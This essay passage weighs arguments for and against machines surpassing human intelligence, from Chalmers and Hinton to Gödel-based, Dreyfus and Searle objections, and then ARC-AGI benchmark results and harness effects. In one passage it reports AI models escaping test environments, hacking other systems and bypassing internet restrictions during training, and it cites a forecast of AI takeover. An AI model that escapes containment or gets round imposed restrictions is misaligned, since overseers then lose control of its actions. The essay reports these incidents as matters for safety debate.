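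The comparison with Go is only partly convincing. The rules of Go settle who won a game, but a contradiction shows only that at least one belief is false, not which one. A model could resolve it by dropping a true belief and end up consistent but mistaken. Mathematics is closer to Go, because a computer can check a proof. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton was delighted when an AI proved a result of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. In medicine, finding out which of two beliefs is wrong may mean waiting for a clinical trial.

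Chalmers gives a different argument that AI will surpass the human level. He argues that engineers will probably create human-level AI by a method they can extend, and that they will soon extend it. The result would be what he calls AI+, or AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

Not every method can be extended like this. Chalmers points out that biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. He admits that brain emulation has a similar defect, because past a certain point, making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. So the emulation argument, which is his better evidence that machines can reach the human level, doesn't by itself show that they can exceed it. An emulated brain might run faster than a real one or help researchers understand intelligence, but getting beyond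 the human level would require some other method.

Machine learning was on Chalmers's list of methods that engineers could probably extend, and its record since 2010 supports him. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and OpenAI got from one to the other without giving up neural networks. (Whether the same method can be extended all the way is a harder question.)

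The last step in Chalmers's argument leads from AI+ to superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI+ would be better than people at designing AI, so it could design something better than itself, which could then do the same. This works only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to this step. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above the starting point, even if the steps never ended.

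This route would then never lead to superintelligence, but it would still produce a machine 21% more intelligent than its human designers. Hinton's remark on Newsnight would therefore come true even if the idea of runaway improvement were wrong.

### Whether anyone will build it

Even if people could build machines that surpass them, it doesn't follow that they will. British Airways and Air France carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, until they retired Concorde in 2003. Supersonic passenger flight was still physically possible, but the aircraft cost too much to run for too few passengers.

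Chalmers builds this gap into his argument. Each of his steps holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war could be a defeater, as could a shortage of energy or money. People might also decide they don't want such machines, or stop each other from building them. He thinks motives are a more likely obstacle than disasters. He notes that even advanced AI might refuse to create its successors if it realised they weren't in its interests.

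He is also much less definite than Hinton about timing. His "before long" means within centuries. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at more than half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Some philosophers have thought that the exceptions weaken the argument too much. Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way, which would leave the argument nearly empty. Chalmers explicitly rejects that reading in his paper. If human-level AI turned out to be beyond human ability, his argument would be refuted, and he couldn't count that as a defeater. He concedes that the line is blurry, since a shortage of computing power, for example, might count as bad luck or as a sign that people never had the capacity. Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers,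 accepts the exceptions but takes them more seriously. He thinks that human life may well end before any singularity, the point at which machines rapidly design ever more intelligent machines.

Hinton says without qualification that it is "just a question of when", so he must think that defeaters are unlikely. His main reason is competition, which he describes as a race between companies to make the smartest possible AI. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports his belief that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but would rather make money. Governments may reason similarly. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States probably wouldn't try to prevent AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

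But Hinton also acts as though people still have a choice. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. He also wants developers to show an independent body that a model is safe before releasing it, much as drug companies must, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026). Both positions are compatible with "when, not whether", since they would allow the machines to be built later. In the Hobart lecture he said that getting rid of AI altogether wasn't feasible because it is too useful in fields such as health care and education.

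Politicians seem to feel the same pull. EU leaders, meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026, treated AI as a strategic topic in its own right for the first time. NTV reports that they discussed international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems and how Europe could develop more of its own models. A government that wants its own models is unlikely to support a permanent ban.

The companies have shown that they can pause training, at least briefly. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable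 models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI's pauses deserve some weight, because a cynic would have predicted none. But the company chose to pause, could resume when it liked, and wanted to improve its safeguards before carrying on. By late November its GPT-6.2 Astra was among the most capable models in the world. Pauses like these delay AGI by weeks or months, and they are very weak evidence that nobody will ever build it.

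A worse incident could bring a much longer halt. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in Toronto in November 2026 that if laboratories build as fast as they can, the chance of AI taking over is roughly even. His forecast, as reported in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), assumes that nobody intervenes. Governments that believed it would have an excellent reason to intervene, so wider acceptance of such forecasts makes it less safe to assume that building will continue.

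Whether somebody would eventually build AGI despite a ban depends on how the chance of success changes from year to year. If it stays at 5% a year, the chance that somebody succeeds within 50 years is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and it approaches certainty over time. If the yearly chance instead starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year, because inspectors get better at finding secret data centres, the chance that anybody ever succeeds is only about 40%. Cheaper chips and better methods would push the yearly chance up, so it would take very determined enforcement to keep it shrinking. Such enforcement seems unlikely at present, but not impossible.

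### More intelligent, or better at everything

Even if machines become more intelligent than people, they might not be better at every task. People are much more intelligent than dogs, but police forces still use dogs to find drugs. Overall ability can rise while a particular ability lags behind, and a single exception is enough to make "better at every task" false. In the Hobart lecture, Hinton suggested that a superintelligence would beat you in a debate about anything, but a machine could do that and still be unable to mend a pipe.

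The chance that machines will be able to do every task can be much lower than the chance for any one task, even when no individual task looks hard. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 99% chance, for each of 100 tasks, that machines will be able to do it by 2050. If the tasks were independent, the chance that machines could do all 100 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real tasks aren't independent, because one advance often helps with many of them, so the true figure would be higher, though it could never exceed the chance for the hardest task on the list.

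Chalmers sees this problem and restates his argument without assuming that intelligence is one thing. He starts with an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since a system that programs well could write one that programs better. He asks which other abilities would improve along with it. He expects intelligence to correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom, depending on how intelligence is measured, but regards the strength of these correlations as an open question.

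He answers this by arguing that a machine needn't have an ability itself if it can create another machine that does. An AI with no hands could design a robot plumber. This is probably the best route from "more intelligent than us" to "better than us at every task", but it is slow. Somebody has to build the factory, get the robot approved and find customers who will pay for it, and each of these steps could fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

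### A claim without a date

The claim that machines will eventually surpass humans sets no date, so waiting can never refute it. Predictions with dates can be proved wrong, and Chalmers lists several. The statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described how intelligent machines might design better ones, expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. Neither prediction came true, but that doesn't show that machines will never surpass humans.

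Evidence can still count against this argument. If neuroscientists found that the brain relied on something no machine could reproduce, its first premise would be false. Decades of heavy spending with little progress should also make people less confident. Chalmers thinks the failures of earlier AI methods were a reason for this kind of caution, because many of the optimistic predictions had seemed reasonable at the time. But AI has recently made rapid progress on most tests, so confidence that AGI will eventually arrive should have risen since he wrote.

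Hinton also gives dates, which could turn out to be wrong. His latest forecast is that AI will become more intelligent than people in three to ten years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). If people are still more intelligent in late 2036, that forecast will have failed, though he could keep saying that it's only a question of when.

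## Arguments that machines can never match humans at everything

Hinton assumes that the brain is a mechanism, so a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does. Philosophers and scientists have disputed this for more than 60 years. Some argue that people can do things no computer ever will. Others argue that a computer would understand nothing, however well it performed. People cite both arguments as proof that AGI is impossible, but a machine that understood nothing might still do every task.

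To prove that machines can never match humans at everything, one would have to find something that people can do and no possible machine could. This is difficult because many limits on computers also apply to people.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, precise enough for a computer to check each step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved.

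Gödel numbered the formulas and proofs of a system S, so that claims about what S can prove became claims about whole numbers. He then constructed a formula G that amounts to "S cannot prove this formula". If S could prove G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which contradicts G and would make S inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true because that is what it states.

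The British philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a fixed design, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can't produce S's Gödel formula, G.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the same goes for any other machine.

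Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the new system has its own Gödel formula, which it can't prove. Programming the machine to add Gödel formulas forever doesn't help either, because the rule for adding them is part of a fixed design, and the enlarged system also has a Gödel formula it can't prove.

Most critics attack the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if S is consistent*, and S can prove that much itself. To outdo the machine, the person has to know that S is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if a person's reasoning amounts to such a system, it can't prove its own consistency either, and the person is no better off than the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*,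 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas published his paper.

Lucas replies that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw one of the statements when they notice. By contrast, he argues, an inconsistent system can prove every statement, and no sane person would assert every statement. He adds that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all. Even if so, the assumption could still be false. Lucas himself points out that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to contain contradictions.

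Even someone who knew that her reasoning was consistent would need to write down the system behind it before she could find its Gödel formula. Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, objected in 1967 that a system describing a whole human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. We could then be machines without ever being able to find out which machine we are. Lucas later answered that other mathematicians could help, and so could computers, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. (It would be an odd victory for the mind if it needed a computer to win.)

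C. H. Whiteley's reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), compares Lucas's argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. Nobody would conclude that the rest of us have a different kind of mind from his. For anyone who can make assertions, there is some true sentence like this that they can't consistently assert, so finding one for a machine doesn't show that the machine is inferior.

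The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, must then be sound too, and I can see that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But on that assumption my reasoning is F′, which can't prove its own Gödel formula. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

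The disputed premise here is that I know my reasoning is sound. Chalmers thinks this is the argument's weakest point and tries to show that the premise leads to a contradiction. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which Percy Heawood found the flaw only in 1890. Penrose answered that mathematicians make correctable mistakes but are sound about what they find "unassailably" true. McDermott considered this too vague, and it does seem to rely on hindsight, since a mathematician in 1885 could easily have counted Kempe's theorem as proved beyond doubt.

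Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thought that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Even if Lucas was right, the exception that would make "every task" false is different for each machine. He called the question that a machine can't answer "niggling", and he accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect. Every machine has a formula it can't produce, but another machine can always produce that formula, as Alan Turing had already pointed out in 1950. Lucas replied that he was asking whether any single machine could be equivalent to a mind. That is a reasonable question for a philosopher, but whether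 machines will be able to do all human work doesn't depend on one machine doing everything.

It is also unclear how the argument would apply to a large language model, which makes mistakes and sometimes contradicts itself. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what an inconsistent system can assert. Lucas would say that a fallible machine that corrects itself is still subject to the theorem, but a machine only has to match human mathematicians, who are fallible too. He also allowed that a sufficiently complex machine might have "a mind of its own" and get the Gödel question right, but said it would then no longer count as a machine. So part of his conclusion is true by definition, and it wouldn't prevent anyone from building such a system and calling it AI.

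Penrose went further and argued that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Stanley Klein objected that quantum effects would be hard to find in something as warm as the brain. Even if Penrose is right about the physics, his argument rules out only ordinary computers, not a device built to use the same physics.

### Skill without rules

The Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his argument on everyday skill rather than mathematics. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, AI researchers mostly wrote programs as explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus argued that human experts don't work by following rules. A learner driver may change gear at a speed her instructor has told her, but an experienced driver responds to the whole situation.

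He also argued that rules alone can't explain how people know what to do, even in principle. "Keep a safe distance" means something different in rain, in a traffic jam and behind a cyclist. If a driver needed a further rule to apply it in each case, she would need more rules to apply those, and so on without end, so at some point she has to know what to do without a rule.

To conclude from this that computers are limited, Dreyfus must assume that they can only follow rules. That is true of a computer running a neural network only in a different sense of "rule". It follows rules of arithmetic for multiplying weights and adding up the results, but none of these is about driving, and no programmer wrote one that is. The neurons of an expert driver likewise obey the laws of physics without the driver following any rule. Dreyfus's objection was powerful against the AI of his time, because researchers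 never managed to write common sense down as rules, but it doesn't apply to systems that learn.

In the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid his objection to explicit rules, but he raised a new one about generalisation. Any set of examples fits many different patterns, and a network has to pick out the one that a person would. He told a story about an army network that seemed to have learned to recognise tanks in photographs but was actually distinguishing sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, but researchers have documented many similar mistakes. Dreyfus suspected that a network would need a body, needs and emotions like ours to generalise as we do.

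Dreyfus argued that a machine without a body or needs could not generalise as people do. Language models are evidence against this, at least for text. They have neither, yet they generalise well enough that GPT-4.5 usually passed for the human in a Turing test. Dreyfus may still be right that physical skills require a body, but engineers can give a machine a body.

Dreyfus's argument also depends on the false assumption that a machine must work as people do to perform as well. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does. It was exactly the kind of program that Dreyfus criticised.

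The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor raised a related worry about relevance. If you move a cup, you know at once that the coffee has moved too and that the price of tea hasn't changed. Deciding which beliefs to revise after an event is called the frame problem, and solving it in its general form takes an unmanageable amount of computing. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) treats this as a claim that human-level language *may* be out of reach for machines, because Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve the problem exactly. People use shortcuts and are sometimes wrong, and the argument doesn't rule out a machine doing the same.

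### The brain as a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body together. They say that no mathematics can model such a system adequately and that, because computers can only run mathematical models, no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

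They use "complex system" to mean a system, such as a brain, whose many parts interact in ways that change over time. The effect of an event in such a system depends on its context, and small differences can grow into large ones. The solar system, by contrast, has few important parts, which interact in a fixed way, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. A complex system also keeps moving into states it has never been in before, which matters for machine learning because a model trained on past data is reliable only to the extent that new cases resemble the old ones.

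Nobody may well ever be able to predict exactly what a particular brain will do next. That would somewhat weaken Chalmers's emulation argument, although he needs only a simulation that behaves roughly as a person does. The premise that a machine must model the brain to match it is more doubtful. Calculators match accountants at arithmetic, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, without modeling a human brain.

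Landgrebe and Smith reply that many human tasks involve dealing with complex systems, above all other people. In a conversation, each remark changes what the other person will say next, and the same words mean different things depending on what has gone before. No set of recorded conversations is representative of all the ones people could have. They devote one chapter to why machines won't master human language and another to why they won't master social interaction. If they are right, a machine would fail at selling a house or calming a frightened patient, as well as at duplicating a brain.

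However, a human estate agent doesn't have an adequate model of her client either. She guesses, notices when she has guessed wrong, and asks. A machine would match her if it handled unpredictable clients as well as she does. Weather is also a complex system that nobody can forecast exactly, yet computers forecast it much better than any person could by looking at the sky.

Their prediction about language already looks doubtful. A defender could fairly say that a judge in a Turing test sees only a short exchange, while mastering language means coping with months of conversation. Models may always do worse than people over such long stretches, but that has to be tested, since it doesn't follow from the mathematics of complex systems.

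### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept much more of Hinton's view. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody could find one by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They call this result the Ingenia Theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia.

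Ingenia has ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. The samples contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a roughly human way. For a situation s, let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a person might show. She succeeds if

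Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, that rate is 5%. The margin ε(n) can be tiny and may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. So Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than chance, and her method only has to work with a probability that isn't negligible.

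A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps. If the time grows as 2ⁿ instead, solving the problem takes about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40 trillion years on a computer doing a billion steps a second.

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a quick solution to one problem would also give a quick solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given sample strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. You are guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions that most computer scientists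 believe but nobody has proved.

Suppose Ingenia did have a fast learning method. You could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run it several times, test the resulting programs on fresh samples, and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, you would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance". This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible under those assumptions, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

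Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys". They say this also applies to AI meant to reproduce a single human ability, such as language or reasoning. They consider the problem facing Ingenia, the hypothetical engineer in their argument, a lower limit on the difficulty of the real one, because real engineers have worse data than she does.

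Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the distribution D. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is human behaviour, but in the reduction it is whatever source of labelled strings the hard problem supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour very well but fail on those strings, and so be no use for solving Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn from *every* source of data, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

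The mathematics of the proof would not change if "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels that people give to photographs". The proof would then show that computers can't feasibly learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but neural networks did so successfully in 2012. It would also show that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones, a trivial task.

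Human behaviour has regularities that arbitrary data need not have. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always obey the rules. A learner can exploit such regularities if its design favours the right kind of pattern, a preference researchers call an inductive bias. Image-recognition networks did well partly because their structure suited the way natural images are organised. No practical learner would find the pattern in labels produced by a cryptographic scrambling function. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour is more like those labels than like natural images.

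One could argue that machines can't learn everything people do because people can carry out algorithms, perhaps including ones that scramble data. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper for anything complicated. Learning would be easier if the training data included their written steps. If someone encrypted a message with a secret random key and the data didn't include the key, no machine could learn to predict the result, but this would be uninteresting because another person couldn't predict it either.

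The theorem's low bar is also a problem for the argument, because a language model predicts the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is what its training rewards. Van Rooij and colleagues expect this kind of success to disappear under rigorous testing, and point out that intractable problems can be easy when n is small. No finite set of tests can refute a claim about what happens as n grows, but the theorem gives no value of n at which learning becomes infeasible, so it can't show that the situations people face at work are past that point.

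The existence of people is a further difficulty for this argument. In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy notes that a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is computationally intractable, then either the standard assumptions are false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. As with Chalmers's evolutionary argument, our existence can't rule out a fluke. Evolution also produced humans without imitating an existing species, so the problem it solved differed from Ingenia's. Children face a problem closer to Ingenia's. They learn the language and customs of whatever community they grow up in, so a learner with the right inductive bias must be able to learn human behaviour. Engineers might still never find that bias, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that they will.

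### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argues that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the book instructs, and passes them back. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer running the rulebook's instructions as a program has nothing the man lacks, so running the program wouldn't make it understand Chinese either.

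The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics reply that his brain would then support a second mind, which understands Chinese but which he can't introspect. This sounds strange, but our intuitions may be unreliable in a case as unusual as a man who has memorised billions of rules.

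Whether machines can match people doesn't depend on who is right about Searle's Chinese room, because Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. A patient who asks it in Chinese how many tablets to take gets the right number whether or not it understands her. One could add the premise that some tasks require real understanding, but Searle doesn't, and his own example counts against it for written conversation.

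Searle argued that the right program is not sufficient by itself for understanding. He accepted that machines can understand, because he regarded the brain as a biological machine and thought an artificial one with the same causal powers would understand too.

### What the arguments would rule out

If Landgrebe and Smith were right, machines could never equal people at open-ended conversation or at jobs that depend on it. Those jobs make up a large part of the economy, so theirs is the most far-reaching of these claims about performance.

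If the Ingenia Theorem applied to human behaviour, it would also rule out machines matching humans across a wide range of abilities, but only in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program is possible in principle. Guerzhoy classifies their argument as one about what machines can learn, and finds that a surprising number of other objections to language models are too.

If Lucas is right, each machine is unable to assert one formula that a person could. Penrose's argument would imply a larger limitation if mathematicians constantly relied on some insight that no computer can have. But in that case computers should do badly at research-level mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath. Dreyfus's original argument would rule out equal skill for programs made of handwritten rules, though chess is already an exception. His later argument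 would at most require a learning machine to have something like a human body and human needs.

Searle's argument would show only that a machine can't understand just by running the right program. A nurse robot could give the right doses and pass every other practical test without feeling any sympathy for its patients. The lack of sympathy would matter a great deal to some patients, and it would also matter to anyone deciding how to treat the robot.

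## Arguments that present methods will fall short

A critic can accept everything Hinton believes about brains and still think that today's AI is the wrong kind of machine to become AGI. This is a weaker claim than saying AGI will never arrive. If it is right, AGI will come later or by another route. Hinton could still say that AGI is just a question of when, but his forecast of three to ten years would be less likely to be right.

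The claim is hard to test because "present methods" keep changing. In 2022 the phrase meant a network that was trained mainly to predict text and answered immediately. By 2026 it meant the same kind of network with far more reinforcement learning, time to reason before answering, and tools for running code. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its latest puzzles, reports that in March 2026 text predictors without the reasoning step still did badly on puzzles from 2019. So critics who thought larger text predictors wouldn't be enough have been right so far. But the fix took only a few years and kept the neural network. A gap that engineers can fill this way delays AGI much less than one that needs a new kind of machine.

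### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded ARC Prize, thinks most tests measure the wrong thing, because a system that has practised on a million similar problems can be very skilled without being intelligent. In 2019 he proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. His foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

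Neural networks look weak by this standard because their weights come from enormous numbers of examples, whereas a person can often work out a rule from two or three. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and a computer can check the answers exactly. Human reasoning, it adds, isn't tied to knowledge in this way. (That seems too strong. Few lawyers reason well about turbine blades.)

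Each puzzle in Chollet's original set, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. People need about 30 seconds to solve one of these puzzles and about five minutes for one from the harder ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

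ARC Prize scored OpenAI's o3 at 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. That December, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI still needed new ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% by July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November.

Some of that rise may come from practice. A company can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer, and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning included references to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. A model trained on many similar puzzles can solve new ones with less learning on the spot, which is the ability the puzzles were supposed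 to measure.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes this harder by replacing the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. It has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The official score comes from private games, which the designers deliberately made different from the 25 public ones.

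The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h moves and the AI takes a moves, then

credit for the level = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that needs 20 moves where the human needed 10 gets 25%. One that needs 100 would get 1%, but the test stops a model at five times the human's number of moves. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

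At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. That is less than a tenth of the credit available for the first level, which serves as a tutorial and is worth almost 7%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25%, using an earlier baseline, the second-best of ten human players. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

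Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose very rapidly, from 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September under the standard rules.

### Why one model got two scores

A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and compresses older material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

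OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of earlier models' attempts, which prompted OpenAI to examine its own model's. The harness was deleting the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

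The new setup was also not built specifically for this test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark.

The difference between Astra's two scores suggests that it fell short under the standard rules mostly because it lost its reasoning between moves, not because the games were too hard for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. Human players also remember their reasoning between moves, so the higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people. The lower score is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

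The same model produced both scores, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The comparable rise was from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a large one. The higher score doesn't show lasting learning either, because what Astra works out during a game goes into the record of that session and doesn't change its weights.

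With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting beat the median human on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average, although ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more moves than a person. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, before small bonuses.

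Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. This benchmark saturated in less than six months. The gap that Chollet described has closed for small games with fixed rules, but it may not have closed for larger tasks or those without fixed rules.

### Whether a pass shows a general method

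Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that inferring general intelligence from a high test score is a logical fallacy, because a correct answer doesn't reveal how the system reached it. He imagines a company that generates every plausible grid puzzle and pays people to label each one with its rule. A model trained on the labels could pass ARC-AGI-1, but the people would have done the reasoning.

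A model can score well on a puzzle test without being generally intelligent. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles after a little over four hours of training and testing on one chip, but it solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Handmade help can also make scores misleading. With a harness that researchers had built around a few public ARC-AGI-3 games, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and zero on another.

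The scores of weaker models also support Roitblat. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles in November 2026 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3's games, so whatever let it solve the puzzles helped it little in the games.

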